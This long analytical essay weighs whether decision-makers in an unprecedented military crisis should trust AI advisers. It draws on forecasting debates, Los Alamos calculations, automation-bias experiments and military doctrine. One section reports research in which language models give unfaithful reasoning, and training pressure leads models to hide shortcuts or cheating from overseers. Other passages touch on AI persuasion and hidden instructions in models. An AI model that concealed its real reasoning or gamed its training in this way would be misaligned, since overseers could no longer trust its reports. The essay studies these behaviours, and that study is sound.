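Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong reference class. He argued that the closest parallel to self-improving AI, if there was one, was the first molecule that copied itself. For some nine billion years before that, the universe held stars and rocks that passed nothing on to their successors, and nobody extrapolating from them would have predicted animals. Someone who reasoned about the effects of copying with occasional errors might have come closer, though Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have managed it himself.

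Hanson's best reply was that every forecast, including a causal one, leaves out most of the details. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we consider its length and the mass of its head and ignore its colour. The test is whether the chosen features have proved useful before. Thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts himself. This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers causal reasoning to track records, because a causal model made for one occasion has no track record either.

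Yudkowsky answered that choosing which features matter already takes causal reasoning. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still very awkward to carry. To see that length also matters, a person has to picture trying to fit the pin into the tool kit.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts have both held up poorly. They considered two ways of building machine intelligence, writing it by hand and copying a human brain, but the systems that arrived acquired their abilities by training on data. Hanson later told the research group AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too slow. Yudkowsky has conceded that AI advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than his view had implied. He was closer on speed,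 but several rival companies now have models of similar strength, which is more like what Hanson expected.

### Using "outside view" to end an argument

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute with a complaint about method in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), though he accepted the experiments on planning. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, just as they had the time before. They would have predicted better by asking "When did I finish last time?" and thinking no further. That is sensible for essays because each new one is much like the earlier ones.

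The origins of brains, farming and industry are too different to treat as samples of one kind of event. Yet Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Another blogger had dismissed the idea of runaway AI because it belonged to the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky objected that both were using the homework experiments to support something quite different. He also pointed out that whatever happens, people will be able to name a fitting class afterwards. They could compare a takeover by one AI to the origin of life, or a speedup of the whole economy to the start of farming.

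Hanson called the charge unfair because he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. A commenter added that someone can predict that a type of evidence will prove weak without refusing to hear it, which seems right. A minister can reasonably tell the staff that an AI's causal story will get little weight. But the staff can then ask which experience shows that such stories fail, and whether it came from cases at all like the current one.

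The phrase itself causes some of the trouble. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the things he had heard people call the outside view. Besides reference class forecasting, they include:

- extending a trend;
- averaging the results of several methods;
- adjusting an estimate to allow for a suspected bias;
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom;
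- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction;
- starting from a low prior, sometimes one based on nothing but intuition.

Kokotajlo's list for "inside view" is just as mixed as his list for "outside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The rest got undeserved credit from the experiments that support reference classes. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

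An official who tells the minister that "on the outside view, this plan will fail" might have checked how forty past blockades turned out, or might just find the plan strange. The warning deserves far more weight if it rests on the past cases. Kokotajlo also thought that reference classes work best when there are plenty of past cases. He therefore considered it backwards to insist, as people commonly do, on the outside view when nothing similar has happened before.

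A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give up those words. Another reader had kept both terms to mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version sensible but stood by his own. Who is right matters little to a decision-maker, as long as someone asks which method produced the estimate.

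### Two calculations at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether it might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They had no past cases to count. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against it in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first test. By then they were also considering the much larger hydrogen bomb.

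A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The most likely fuel is nitrogen, so the physicists assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they collided hard enough to touch, and that all the energy released would stay in place and heat the air. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger. The region loses energy when its hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

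The calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over a hundred billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Electrons would also pass energy to the light travelling through them, cooling a large fireball even more. The report still called for more work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". A fuller calculation in 1979 confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans can burn in this way.

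A track record could hardly have served the same purpose, because anyone alive to read it would find only cases in which the atmosphere survived.

The same laboratory got a later calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and an actual yield of 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

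Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the standard explanation for decades was false. It held that the designers had overlooked how much a reaction in lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add to the explosion. But when Los Alamos recalculated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and the rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results with its own codes. The explanation had been plausible because physicists knew little about the reaction. One of the first papers on it came out on the day of the test, with an estimate about seven times too low. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, and think the full reason may never be known.

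Castle Bravo counts against causal reasoning twice. The designers' model was wrong by a factor of more than two, and experts then accepted a neat causal story about the error for most of seventy years.

The arguments themselves give some indication of which of the two calculations to trust, though the laboratory's reputation would not have. LA-602 only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and it used values for the unknowns that made the danger look worse. Bravo's designers needed an actual figure for a new fuel, so errors in either direction mattered. An AI adviser's claims differ in the same way. "The risk of war is 2%" requires everything in the model to be about right, while "Even if every enemy vessel fires and every shot hits, the port stays open" can still be true if the model contains several mistakes.

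Strategists can rarely set bounds as firm as the one in LA-602, because an enemy, unlike nitrogen, can adapt to the plan. The parts of a war between AI-equipped powers are familiar, but some may behave differently in the new combination. If they do, Yudkowsky's condition that the parts be similar no longer holds.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

People can make a rough allowance for errors like Bravo's. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is flawed. The two cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add up:

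P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Take a less extreme case, in which the stated risk is one in a million, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about eleven in a million, compared with a stated risk of one in a million. The other ten in a million come from the possibility of a flaw. A more refined calculation that cut the stated risk to one in a billion would lower the total only to about ten in a million.

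Most arguments have a higher than 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A standard search routine in the programming language Java contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused failures only on very large lists.

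To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The same steps apply to the AI adviser's 2% estimate for the clash in the strait. Suppose the staff assign a probability of 0.9 to the theory (states with nuclear weapons avoid escalating over machines), 0.8 to the model of this enemy and 0.99 to the arithmetic. The probability that the argument is sound is then about 0.71. If it is flawed, the staff have to fall back on something else, most obviously a base rate. With the illustrative 10% for crises between nuclear powers, the overall risk of war is 4.3%, which is above the government's limit of 3%. With the 4% for all militarised disputes, it is 2.6%, which is below the limit, so the fleet would sail.

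Reasoning from causes therefore doesn't remove the reference class problem. Someone who reasons this way and admits that the reasoning may be wrong needs a fallback estimate from some reference class, and some idea of how often such reasoning is wrong, which is a kind of track record. The stronger the argument, the less the fallback matters. If the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, the two reference classes lead to estimates of 2.4% and 2.1%, and the fleet can sail on either estimate.

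A second, independent argument also helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Los Alamos applied this idea when it asked Livermore to check the Bravo result with different codes. Asking a second language model to check the first is a weaker test, because the two have probably learned from much of the same text and may share a mistake.

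### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Someone who reads LA-602 can follow the calculation that supports its conclusion. A language model can also produce pages of reasoning for its recommendation, but that reasoning may have had little to do with how it reached the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models a few sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models were more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a model had evidently used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's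 written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem, and training can make it worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had found much the same in 2025, when a model they penalised for writing about its intention to cheat kept cheating and hid the intention. The explanation a minister reads is probably more exposed to this pressure than the reasoning behind it, since developers do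 train models to give answers that people rate highly.

Defenders of causal reasoning can reply that the origin of an argument doesn't matter if the argument is good. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is still a correct way to add the numbers, and anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. Likewise, a mathematician can accept a machine's proof once a proof-checking program has verified every step. People also give reasons they thought of afterwards, which their colleagues can still check.

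This works only as far as the argument can be checked, and strategic advice usually can't be checked fully enough. A proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, but an argument for sending the second fleet depends on claims about the enemy's orders, fuel and intentions, which the staff may be unable to confirm in an hour. The argument can also be correct in every line and still leave out the consideration that should have decided the matter.

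Omissions are a particular worry when the writer is very good at arguing. A convincing case should raise the minister's confidence only if good advice is more likely than bad advice to come with one. Suppose the system can produce a convincing case for 95% of its good recommendations and 90% of its bad ones. A minister who gave a recommendation a 50% chance of being good should raise that to about 51% after reading a convincing case for it. Any further confidence has to come from the parts that the staff have checked themselves.

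An unfaithful explanation is also a poor guide to what the adviser will recommend next. If the adviser chose escalation because that option came first in the staff's list, the staff cannot tell from its written argument about deterrence that reordering the list would change the advice. They can test for this by shuffling the options, rewording the question and asking again. If the recommendation changes, the stated reasons did not decide it. If it stays the same, they have ruled out the order and the wording, but the adviser may still be relying on something it has not mentioned.

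## The case for letting human judgement lead

A minister who can't measure an AI adviser's record or rely on its stated reasons may decide to trust people more. Defenders of human judgement accept that machines forecast many ordinary things better than people do. But they argue that this ability comes from past data, so machines' advice should count least when a situation has no precedent.

### Theories that go beyond the data

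Kahneman, who championed base rates, advised people to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) object that AI and people form beliefs differently. They argue that a language model only reproduces patterns in the text it learned from, whereas people can start from a theory of how something works, even one that the evidence seems to contradict, and then gather the data to test it.

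Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633. Most of it put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would have contradicted Galileo. Felin returned to the idea in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a debate among Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues. He points to models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on texts from before a cut-off date, such as 1913, and says they merely repeat the beliefs of their day. But these models are small, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

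The main example in *Theory Is All You Need* is powered flight. By 1900 the evidence against it looked strong. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest ones struggled to take off. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German flight pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash in 1896. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd in 1903, the *New York Times* guessed that success would take one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

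A forecaster who relied on past attempts or expert opinion would have put the Wright brothers' chance of success near zero. The Wrights instead asked why the earlier machines had failed, and split the task into lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested small wings of many shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated the lift a wing gives. Felin and Holweg call the gap between a belief and the existing data a "data-belief asymmetry", and think new knowledge depends on such gaps.

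*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), by Felin and the Oxford scholar Mari Sako, applies the idea to decisions. Its example is Airbnb. Some investors and hotel experts told the founders they saw no evidence that travellers would stay in strangers' homes, but the founders thought that ratings could create enough trust, and tried it. Felin and Sako would use AI for recurring, well-defined problems with plenty of data, and people for open-ended problems where data are scarce or disputed. A war between AI-equipped powers is clearly in the second group.

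Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite ARC, a set of puzzles designed to be new to the models tested, on which people then did far better than any AI. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on a harder version, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. AI systems have also proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades. It is no longer plausible that AI systems can't solve new problems.

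AI can learn from puzzles and proofs because someone can check its answers, but strategic advice is hard to score. The management scholar Felipe Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy, but he agrees in Chatterji and colleagues that this is the main obstacle. He wants his field to build tests that AI could learn from. The introduction to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will take over strategic work where its performance is easiest to measure, even if deeper reasoning is needed elsewhere. If so, advice about an unprecedented war would be among the last work that people hand over.

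The Wright brothers are also a convenient example. Felin and Holweg admit they picked it "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or just deluded. Investors can live with this problem. Someone who puts 1 million into each of 100 odd start-ups makes a profit if 97 fail and three return 50 million each. Felin cites research in which venture capitalists who adopted data-driven tools became less likely to back the unusual companies that become rare, huge successes. Unlike an investor, a government that defies the evidence in 100 crises may not survive its first bad mistake.

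A government can copy the wind tunnel by running a small test before it commits. Before deciding on a second fleet, the minister could propose a ten-minute ceasefire over the hotline and see whether the enemy's vessels stop firing. The result would be in no AI's training data. But an AI adviser could suggest the same test, so this is more a reason to experiment than a reason to prefer human advice.

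### Forecasts and aims

A second argument is that people should lead even if machines forecast better. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, including what will happen next, and judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the example of an AI that can predict rain, while a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

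Goldfarb and Lindsay use economics to argue that AI makes good data and good judgement more valuable because it makes prediction cheaper. When the price of a product falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

Decision theory makes the same division. The value of an action is

value of action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

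Even if an AI may supply the probability of each outcome, someone must still judge how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a minister can send a second fleet that would certainly keep a strait open but might cause a war. If keeping the fleet in port gains nothing and risks nothing, the minister should send it when the probability of war is less than *B*/*L*, where *B* is the benefit of an open strait and *L* is the harm of a war. A government that sets this limit at 3% is therefore treating a war as about 33 times as bad as an open strait is good, and should send the fleet if the forecast risk is 2%. A minister who thinks a war would be 100 times as bad has a limit of 1%, and should reject the plan on the same forecast. Better forecasting cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad a war would be, not how likely.

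Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best when data are good and aims are clear:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines can take over, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult aims | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, warn that war may provide neither good data nor clear aims. Data are scarce because there have been few wars to learn from, and skewed because enemies hide and deceive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that forecasts of human behaviour lack the accurate models that physical laws provide for other predictions. Aims are hard to define because ministers and allies disagree about what a port or a strait is worth. Enemies can worsen this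 disagreement by setting allies against one another.

Sako makes a related point about which question to ask. A strategist has to find the problem, unlike an exam candidate, who is given one. The minister's staff might ask the AI whether to send a second fleet when the better question is how to get both sides to switch off automatic return fire. A language model can suggest a different question, and good ones often do, but somebody still has to choose which one the government will pursue.

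The argument supports human control over aims much better than human control over forecasts. It explains why voters might want an elected minister to decide how bad a war would be, but it doesn't show that the minister can estimate the chance of war better than AI when data are sparse. Both may forecast badly in such cases, and AI may still do less badly. A government could then set the values itself and leave the forecasting to AI.

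Goldfarb and Lindsay answer that people can't always set the values in advance. They contrast illnesses that have one standard treatment with diabetes or depression, where the right treatment depends on the patient. The 3% limit might look sensible until the minister learns that a crowded ferry is in the strait. Someone has to be there to notice that the limit no longer matches what the government wants. The person in charge can do that only by understanding the situation well enough to disagree with the plan, and soldiers have long claimed that this is a skill in itself.

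### The commander's eye

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil*, French for a glance, for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that officers acquire this ability through practice, and that relying on AI deprives them of that practice. An officer who approves a machine's plans for ten years may be unable to make one when the machine fails. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that commanders who use similar models will overlook the same things, and that political choices will be hidden in the software, where nobody has to answer for them.

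*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) draws a different warning from Clausewitz. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, fears that commanders will trust numbers that leave out the enemy's will, the soldiers' courage and the poor quality of wartime information. In Vietnam, the United States measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors, and the totals did not show how long the other side was willing to fight. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

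COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planning program, also scores its plans. A plan gains 10 points for destroying an enemy force or taking key terrain, and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The program counts casualties on each side as well. Gallitelli points out that a plan could score well while turning the local population against the army, or missing a manoeuvre that would have avoided most of the fighting. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but people made a similar mistake when they used the body count to measure progress in Vietnam, and a better measure would have helped them too.

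The fear that skills will fade has some support from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. Nobody has comparable figures for generals, because they fight too few wars for anyone to measure a decline.

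*Coup d'œil*, the ability to see at a glance what to do, also depends on relevant experience, a limit its defenders tend to overlook. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only when experts work in an environment regular enough to learn from and have had the chance to learn from it. A fire officer who has seen hundreds of burning buildings meets both conditions. No commander has had any practice in a war between AI-equipped powers, but a commander's intuition may feel just as strong without that practice.

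### People have no precedents either

In the debate in Chatterji and colleagues, Csaszar counters that people also learn from the past. He adds that machines don't have to think as people do to get good results, just as aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Karim Lakhani of Harvard says in the same debate that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. He thinks most new strategies combine existing ideas, which AI can do faster and on a larger scale.

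Lakhani also objects to comparing AI with an ideal strategist. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of the cavities they were looking for. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) finds that national security officials were considerably more overconfident than the volunteers in a large forecasting project. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

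How much weight the machine deserves therefore depends on whose accuracy suffers more in a new situation. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the same quantity, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the person's typical error is *H* and the machine's is *M*, the most accurate average gives the machine a weight of

*H*² / (*H*² + *M*²)

If the machine is typically off by 5 points on familiar questions and the person by 10, the machine's forecast gets 80% of the weight. If a crisis triples both errors, to 15 and 30, it still gets 80%. But if the machine's error grows to 30 while the person's grows only to 15, the machine's share drops to 20%. The argument for human judgement needs something like the second case, which doesn't follow just from the fact that machines learn from the past. Forecasting contests provide some evidence on which case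 is more common.

The best reason to expect the second case has more to do with information than with reasoning. James Evans, a sociologist in the same debate, says people are still better than AI at picking up subtle cues from being in a place. An ambassador may notice over dinner that the other side's defence minister is frightened of his own generals, but the AI can't use that observation if nobody writes it down. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, adds that language models can be surprisingly poor at detecting when information is missing. A minister who knows the ambassador's story can see at once that the AI's analysis leaves it out, and so has a reason to overrule the AI on particular points and to tell it more.

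### Whether the person in charge still decides

Even if human judgement should lead, the person who signs an order may not have used their own judgement. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification software contributed to two accidents that killed three people. An organisational habit of accepting the automated settings made the errors worse. This automation bias is hard to study in real wars, so researchers use experiments.

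*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify aircraft in a military scenario, then could change their answer after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

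Many political leaders probably know a little about AI, which would put them in the group most at risk of trusting it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn tested people on identifying aircraft, a narrow task with a right answer. They chose it partly because junior personnel do it, so the results may not carry over to a cabinet discussing war.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on the AI or to distrust it without good reason. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets had chosen a military career and fewer than half of those invited took part.

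Senior people may instead trust AI too little. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, drew on a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The players in the role of leaders hesitated to act on AI advice, which fits earlier research in which people grew more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. Hesitation can use up the short time a minister has to decide. Still, this was one exercise with much weaker AI than today's, and leaders who see colleagues use AI every day may be less hesitant.

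A leader who starts out cautious about AI advice may also be won over during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. In written conversations, they moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

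A minister with an expert staff and secret intelligence should be harder to persuade than a participant in an online study. But the study's result still weakens the assumption that he can listen to an AI and then make up his own mind, because by the end of the conversation the view he thinks of as his own may largely be the AI's.

### Keeping a separate human view

The simplest remedy is for the minister to write down a judgement before seeing the AI's. If he writes "10% chance of war" and changes it to 2% an hour later, his staff can ask what new fact justified the change. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, with 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These measures reduced over-reliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did. But participants gave the lowest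 ratings to the designs that worked best, so a busy government might well abandon them.

Writing down a view before seeing the AI's advice is also only a partial remedy. It makes it easier to see when someone defers to the machine, but it may not prevent it. In the aircraft experiment, everyone gave an answer before receiving advice, and some people still relied on the algorithm too much.

Evans prefers to show people a disagreement. In his group's experiments, people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did better when the AI was openly biased for or against their first opinion, though they felt less confident. They also did better when they watched two AIs argue from opposite sides of their view. The minister could ask one system to argue for sending the fleet and another to argue against it.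 The two may share mistakes, so a person with other sources should still check what they agree on.

Other proposals apply to the whole organisation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to keep a written account of their reasoning, officers to practise challenging AI advice, and headquarters to be able to work without computers. CSET recommends deciding in advance when a system may be used, testing its operators, certifying units regularly and recording every error. The West Point results suggest that training could help, but they come from a single session on a simple task.

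All of these remedies take time. Writing down a probability takes a minute and arguing with two AIs might take twenty, so both fit into the minister's hour. Neither is possible if the vessels return fire within four seconds. Human judgement can then lead only if people use it beforehand, when they decide what the vessels may do on their own.

A human view kept separate from the AI's can still be wrong. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was. A minister who insists on leading will therefore probably improve the decision if he understands the crisis better than the AI does, and make it worse if he doesn't.

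## The case for acting on machine advice that people cannot fully follow

A minister is most tempted to overrule an AI adviser when the advice is original, because a plan that nobody on his staff would have thought of can look like a mistake. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who holds a chair at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue that commanders will sometimes have to act on such plans without understanding them. They want agreement between several independently developed AI systems to take the place of an explanation.

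### Vicksburg and move 37

Their opening example comes from the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant's campaign to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, had stalled. He decided to march deep into enemy territory, cut loose from his supply lines and attack the city from the rear. This broke the military rules of the day, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman, himself a very able general, predicted defeat. Sherman followed orders anyway, and Grant took the city.

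Supporters of acting on such advice also cite a move that Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Experts at first thought the move, its 37th in the second game, was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human player choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

Hill and Blair expect the same in war. An AI system can search far more possibilities than a human staff can, and it can learn by playing against itself instead of copying people. Commanders make sense of a plan by comparing it with familiar principles and past battles, so the more original a plan is, the harder it is to grasp quickly. Asking the system for an explanation doesn't help much, because the explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Hill and Blair compare such an explanation to telling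 a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Commanders must then either act on advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

Vicksburg supports this less well than it seems. Grant's plan was surprising, but he could have explained it. When Confederate cavalry destroyed his supply depot at Holly Springs in December 1862, he discovered that his army could live off the surrounding farms. Sherman also had a track record on which to base his trust, since he had fought under Grant at Shiloh, and Hill and Blair themselves say that he knew and trusted Grant. Other generals who gave up their supply lines did worse. John Burgoyne cut his link to Canada in September 1777 to march on Albany, and surrendered his British army at Saratoga about a month later.

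Even if the best advice often looks wrong, most advice that looks wrong may still be bad. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them good, and experts object to 10% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. They object to 90 good recommendations and 80 bad ones, so a commander who always sided with them would reject slightly more good advice than bad. If only 600 of the 1,000 are good, the experts object to 60 good ones and 320 bad ones, and the commander should usually listen to them. The case for following strange advice therefore depends on how good the adviser is in this kind of situation, and nobody knows how good an AI adviser would be in a war between AI-equipped powers.

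### Two gates from the artillery

Hill and Blair propose two automatic checks for establishing trust in machine advice, both modelled on field artillery, where gun crews fire only when separately calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. In one check, "calibration by consensus", several AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, analyse the same problem, and a recommendation passes if they converge on it.

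Gunners also expect the first shell to miss, and they use the miss to correct their aim. "Calibration by disagreement" similarly treats conflicting recommendations as a sign of hidden bias, bad data or erratic behaviour that a person should investigate. Both checks run at machine speed, so people don't have to examine every recommendation.

The artillery has two advantages over these checks. Its calculations rest on tables that people have tested by firing many shells, and an observer can usually see the target. Comparing two AI recommendations is more like comparing where two shells landed without knowing where the target is.

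### Advice for a world that changes too fast

In the civilian version of the argument, rapid technological change creates the pressure to rely on AI advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that people may need such advice to understand what is happening at all. Those who rely on it more may then become more successful and gain influence over everyone else.

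In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber considers the possibility that AI systems will design better AI systems and progress will run out of control. He argues that if people everywhere had advisers that reasoned well and in ways others could trust, the advisers would warn of any real danger and governments could coordinate a response. He assumes the advisers will give good answers, but one of his reasons for doubt is that those answers will be hard to check. He also worries that advisers will flatter their users and that AI companies will play down risks from their own products.

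Forethought compared the advice its author hoped for with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave in four scenarios. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development because his safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceiving them, while rivals reportedly continue. The author wanted the models to suggest options between pausing and continuing, point out that the rumours about rivals might be false, and ask whether the head of the company should be deciding this alone. The models mostly analysed the competition in detail and told him what to do. They made a similar mistake with an executive who had to divide computing power between teams. They did better with someone considering a new career and with a Senate aide choosing health bills, where a couple of them mentioned in passing how much good a pandemic bill could do.

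One person did this in a couple of days, using his own opinion as the standard, and he calls the conclusions very tentative. But the failure matters for the consensus check because the models tended to accept the question as the user put it. If the minister asks several models whether to send a second fleet into the strait, they may all say yes without mentioning a ceasefire, and their agreement won't reveal the omission.

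The researcher Carl Shulman, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a more detailed account of how decision-makers could come to trust such advice:

- Developers could train a model on text up to a certain date and score its forecasts of what came next.
- They could find a short list of reasoning rules that work on questions people can check, then train an AI to deceive people while obeying those rules. If it can't, the rules deserve some trust on questions nobody can check.
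- Each party or country could train its own model, or have people it trusts audit someone else's.

Shulman thinks agreement between separately trained models would persuade outsiders. It would be like the agreement among scientists of every religion, who give the same dates for the dinosaurs even though their religions disagree about how the world began.

He acknowledges three limits. A forecaster can be tested on the lives of a million workers, which are nearly independent of one another, but there is only one world history to test it on. Training a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also reveals part of the answer to a question about unemployment. A country that is behind in AI may be unable to tell whether a rival's model contains hidden instructions.

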